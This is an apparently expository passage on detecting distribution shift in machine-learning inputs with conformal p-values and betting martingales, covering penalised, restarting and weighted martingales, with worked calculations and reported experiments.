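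The bet b(p) = 1.5 − p increases the wealth when the p-value is below 0.5. Suppose that after a change, every p-value is 0.2. Each input then multiplies the wealth by 1.3. Since 1.3¹⁷ is about 87 and 1.3¹⁸ is about 112, the alarm goes off after 18 inputs, although an alarm that tests each input separately at the 5% level would flag none of them.

Other bets suit other kinds of change. The power martingale uses b(p) = ε · p^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 multiplies the wealth by almost 16, but steady p-values of 0.2 multiply it by only 1.12 per input, so the alarm would need 42 inputs instead of 18. A bettor can divide the wealth among several bets, including ones that increase it when p-values are high and so detect drift towards the centre.

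A fair bet still loses money on most paths. If the stream doesn't change, the average wealth under the bet 1.5 − p stays at 1 only because of rare large wins, while the typical wealth shrinks by about 4.4% per input, to about 10⁻⁷⁹ after 4,000 inputs. If p-values then drop to 0.2, wealth takes about 700 inputs to reach 100. Monitoring that works well for an early change can therefore be very slow to detect one that comes after a long normal period.

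### Changed inputs join the ranking

When each score is ranked among all earlier ones, scores from after a change enter the comparison and make later changed inputs look ordinary.

Suppose 100 normal inputs precede the change, and every changed input scores higher than all of them. The k-th changed input is then equally likely to take any of the top k ranks, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and k/(100 + k). The average p-value rises from about 0.05 for the tenth changed input to 0.25 for the hundredth and 0.45 for the nine-hundredth. An average of 0.5 would be no evidence of change. If the change is smaller, the evidence may fade before the detector raises an alarm.

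A fixed reference set prevents this contamination but reintroduces calibration error. With 1,000 reference scores, the average p-value of normal inputs typically misses 0.5 by about 0.009. If the average is 0.49, a bettor who learns to make a small bet on low p-values increases their wealth by about 0.06% per input and reaches an alarm threshold of 100 after about 7,700 normal inputs. The alarm has detected a real difference between the reference sample and the distribution it came from, even though the inputs still follow that distribution.

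### A penalty for calibration error

Shaer and colleagues proposed a conditional martingale in 2026 that keeps the reference set fixed and charges the bettor for this error. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the method and improve on it. Let q be the share of the n reference scores that are no higher than the new score, so a strange input has a high q. The bet is

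b(q) = 1 + κ · ( η(q − 1/2) − |η|ε )

Here η, between −1 and 1, sets the direction and size of the bet, and κ = 1/(1/2 + ε) keeps the wealth from becoming negative. The penalty ε is the width of a confidence band for the true distribution of normal scores. A standard choice is ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which makes the band contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference set. The formula for κ assumes a constant width, but the width can also vary with q.

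If the band holds, no bet is profitable on average while the stream is normal, so Ville's inequality still applies. The total probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% when α and δ are both 5%.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.043. If every changed input has q = 0.8, the largest bet multiplies the wealth by 1.47, compared with 1.6 without the penalty, so the wealth takes 12 inputs to reach 100 instead of 10. The penalty matters more for small changes, because the bettor profits only if the average q differs from 0.5 by more than ε. If the scores are Gaussian, their mean must shift by more than about 0.15 standard deviations with 1,000 reference inputs, or about half a standard deviation with 100.

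Shaer and colleagues update η after every input with an online learning algorithm. Small bets still incur the penalty during a long normal period, so they added a warm-up period without bets and a rule that sets small bets to zero. The best settings depend on when the change will happen, which the operator doesn't know.

### Restarting the bettor at every input

Liu and colleagues remove these settings by dividing the initial wealth among bettors who start at different times. The bettor assigned to input s keeps a share

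πₛ = ln 2 · ( 1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2) )

in cash until then, so it loses nothing beforehand. The shares add up to 1 and decrease slowly. Once active, the bettor divides its money among cash, the largest bet on high scores and the largest bet on low scores. It uses the average of all constant divisions, weighted by how much each would have earned since the start. This strategy, Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, has no step size to tune.

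The bettor that starts at input 4,001 has an initial share of about 2.5 in a million. Its money must grow by a factor of about 40 million to bring the total to 100. If every changed input has q = 0.8, this takes about 46 inputs with the largest bet, and learning the size and direction of the bet takes at most about a dozen more. The constant bet in the earlier example took about 700 inputs.

In general, the expected delay grows with the logarithm of the number of normal inputs before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that any detector that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm must have a delay that grows this way, even if it knows the distributions before and after the change. Older procedures avoid this growth by accepting a weaker guarantee. For example, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure gives one unit of wealth to a new bettor at every input. The expected total wealth then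 grows by one per input even without a change, so the procedure guarantees only that the average run length before a false alarm is at least c when the alarm is set at total wealth c.

The experiments compared the new detector with the conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues and with a standard martingale. One simulation used 1,000 reference scores and shifted the mean of a Gaussian score by one standard deviation. The conditional martingale's median delay was 24 inputs when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal inputs. Across all simulations with 4,000 normal inputs before the shift, the new detector was 2.0 to 4.2 times as fast as the conditional martingale.

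The second test used ImageNet photographs followed by severely corrupted versions, with the uncertainty of a vision transformer's predictions as the score. After 8,000 clean images, the new detector was 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast. With 1,000 reference images, its median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the conditional martingale. It detected 82% of changes within 100 images, while neither earlier method detected any that quickly. It lost this advantage when the change came early. On the simulated data, all the methods had similar delays when the shift came immediately. On the photographs, with 1,000 reference images, the older methods were faster when the shift came after 125 clean images.

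The false alarm rate stayed below 5% in every setting except the standard martingale with 4,000 reference images, where it was 10%. The rates for the photographs are imprecise because that experiment used only ten random seeds, so a false alarm on one seed could account for the 10%.

The theory covers only a change to one new, fixed distribution that some constant bet can detect, although the simulations also included gradual drift. The total computation time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of inputs, so a monitor that runs for years would need further approximations.

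Hennhöfer and colleagues include a similar restarting martingale in the nonconform package. They ran it on 2,000 Shuttle records scored by an isolation forest. After the first 1,000 records, the share of anomalies rose steadily from 0% to 100%. With the alarm set at a wealth of 1,000, both this martingale and a standard one detected the change. That threshold would limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.1% if the p-values met the martingale's conditions. But they describe the results as illustrative because the experiment used a fixed calibration set without a penalty. The only change in the stream was the arrival of anomalies, and a lasting but harmless drift in the normal records could have triggered the same alarm.

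### Evidence from time windows

Some faults, such as a frozen camera, are visible only in the order of the inputs.

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) score short windows of consecutive inputs instead of single inputs. They alter the timing of normal windows, for instance by reversing the frames, shuffling them or skipping every second one, and train a network to recognise which alteration they made. The nonconformity score is the network's error on a new window. If the camera is frozen, reversing the window changes nothing, so the network has no basis for recognising the reversal. The same approach can detect a skidding car, or the irregular stride of a patient with Parkinson's disease. Kaur and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors on driving video and gait recordings.

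CODiT applies several random alterations to each window, computes a conformal p-value for each, and combines them with Fisher's test, which requires the p-values to be independent. CODiT draws the alterations independently, but all the p-values come from the same window, so an unusual normal window can make them all low. In the extreme case where five p-values are always identical, an alarm set at 5% would flag about 16% of normal windows. Ranking the combined value among those of held-out windows would restore the guarantee on the false alarm rate if the windows were exchangeable, but overlapping windows from one drive are not.

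Cai and Koutsoukos use martingales for a similar purpose in simulated cars. One version of their detector draws several reconstructions of each camera image from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and generates similar ones. It then computes a p-value for each reconstruction and combines the p-values into a martingale. Another version uses a network trained to map normal images close to a single point. It scores each new image by its distance from that point and computes the martingale from the p-values in a sliding window of recent images.

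They tested the approach on an emergency braking system as the simulated rain became heavier. Heavy rain can make the car misjudge the distance to an obstacle and crash. They report very few false alarms, a detection delay under one second, and a running time similar to that of the car's own networks. The approach also detected lines that an attacker had painted on the road to steer the car off course.

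These results are encouraging for a simulator, but Ville's inequality doesn't justify the thresholds. Reconstructions of the same image do not provide independent evidence. If a rare but normal image has a p-value of 0.01 and ten reconstructions all give about the same value, the power martingale with ε = 0.5 multiplies the wealth by about 5 for each reconstruction, or by nearly ten million in total. The p-value formula also lacks the "+1", so an image that scores above the whole calibration set has a p-value of zero, which makes the wealth infinite. Consecutive video frames are also not exchangeable, even on a normal drive.

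### Tolerating mild covariate shift

A martingale that tests for any change will eventually react to a change of season as well as to a broken camera. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a martingale that tolerates changes in the inputs if reweighting can account for them. It monitors a predictive model and scores each input by the gap between the prediction and the true label, so it needs the label soon after the input arrives.

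WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, scored by their distance to neighbours, and detects covariate shift. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH freezes the calibration set and starts training a classifier to estimate density ratios. The main martingale then bets on weighted p-values instead of ordinary ones. Its null hypothesis after this point has two parts:

- The relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), is the same as before.
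- The new input distribution equals the old one multiplied by the estimated density ratio ŵ(x).

Prinster and colleagues interpret the two martingales together. If only the input martingale grows, the shift is mild and the weights have accounted for it. If both grow, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data for reweighting to work. If only the main martingale grows, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

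They tested this on data from a medical expenditure survey. After 500 test inputs, they shifted the population in a way that made prediction easier. The model's prediction ranges, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, then contained it more often. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The weighted ranges became narrower while keeping their 90% coverage.

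In one experiment, the brightness of CIFAR-10 images was increased in stages. When the mildest increase affected less than half the stream, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale also stayed below its threshold when a medium increase affected 60% of images, but raised an alarm when the strongest increase affected 70%. These results are averages over only five runs.

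An alarm from the main martingale means that at least one part of the null hypothesis is false. The labels may have changed meaning, the inputs may have left the region the old data cover, or the classifier may have estimated the weights badly. Only a change in the labels' meaning necessarily makes the model's old answers wrong. For example, snow that is absent from the reference data could trigger the alarm even if the model still classifies every sign correctly.

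The lack of an alarm is also ambiguous if an operator reweights without labels, because weights learned from the stream can make a fault count as normal, as they did with the washed-out frames. WATCH can detect harm after reweighting because it has the additional information in the labels.

The false-alarm guarantee also has gaps. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem after publication because weighted p-values can depend on each other unless the data meet an extra condition, which they note WATCH's null hypothesis does meet. But the theorem applies to ranks among all inputs so far, whereas WATCH freezes its calibration set to save computation. The calibration error that Shaer and colleagues penalise could therefore accumulate in WATCH too.

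### Alarms that require a rise in errors

If labels are available, the operator can test for harm directly. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed sequential tests that raise an alarm only when a model's error rate or another measure of loss rises above an acceptable level.

In a simple version of such a test, the operator accepts an error rate of up to 10%, and a bettor's wealth is multiplied by 2.8 after each error and by 0.8 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 · 2.8 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. At lower rates, the bettor loses on average. Ville's inequality again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided the chance of an error, given the past, never exceeds 10%. If the error rate rises to 30%, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 30 labelled inputs. A change of season that leaves the error rate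 at or below 10% remains within the null hypothesis, however different the images look.

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed. The table gives the average number of inputs between the change and the alarm, using weighted prediction ranges. A prediction range counts as an error when the true value falls outside it. The tests in the middle columns limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Those in the last two columns instead target an average run length of 20,000 inputs, and WATCH uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure there.

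| Dataset | WATCH, 1% ever | Error test, 1% ever | WATCH, run length | Error test, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the stricter guarantee, WATCH was three to five times as fast as the error test. With the weaker one, the difference was much smaller, and the two methods tied on the bike-sharing data. WATCH is faster partly because it tests a broader hypothesis, counting any change in the prediction errors as evidence even if the ranges still contain the true value. The error test ignores such changes, and it also needs an extra set of held-out data to estimate the original error rate.

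The delays in the table are for a stream in which every input is labelled. If people label only one road sign in 50, the 30 labels in the simple example require 1,500 signs, and the labelling itself adds to the delay.
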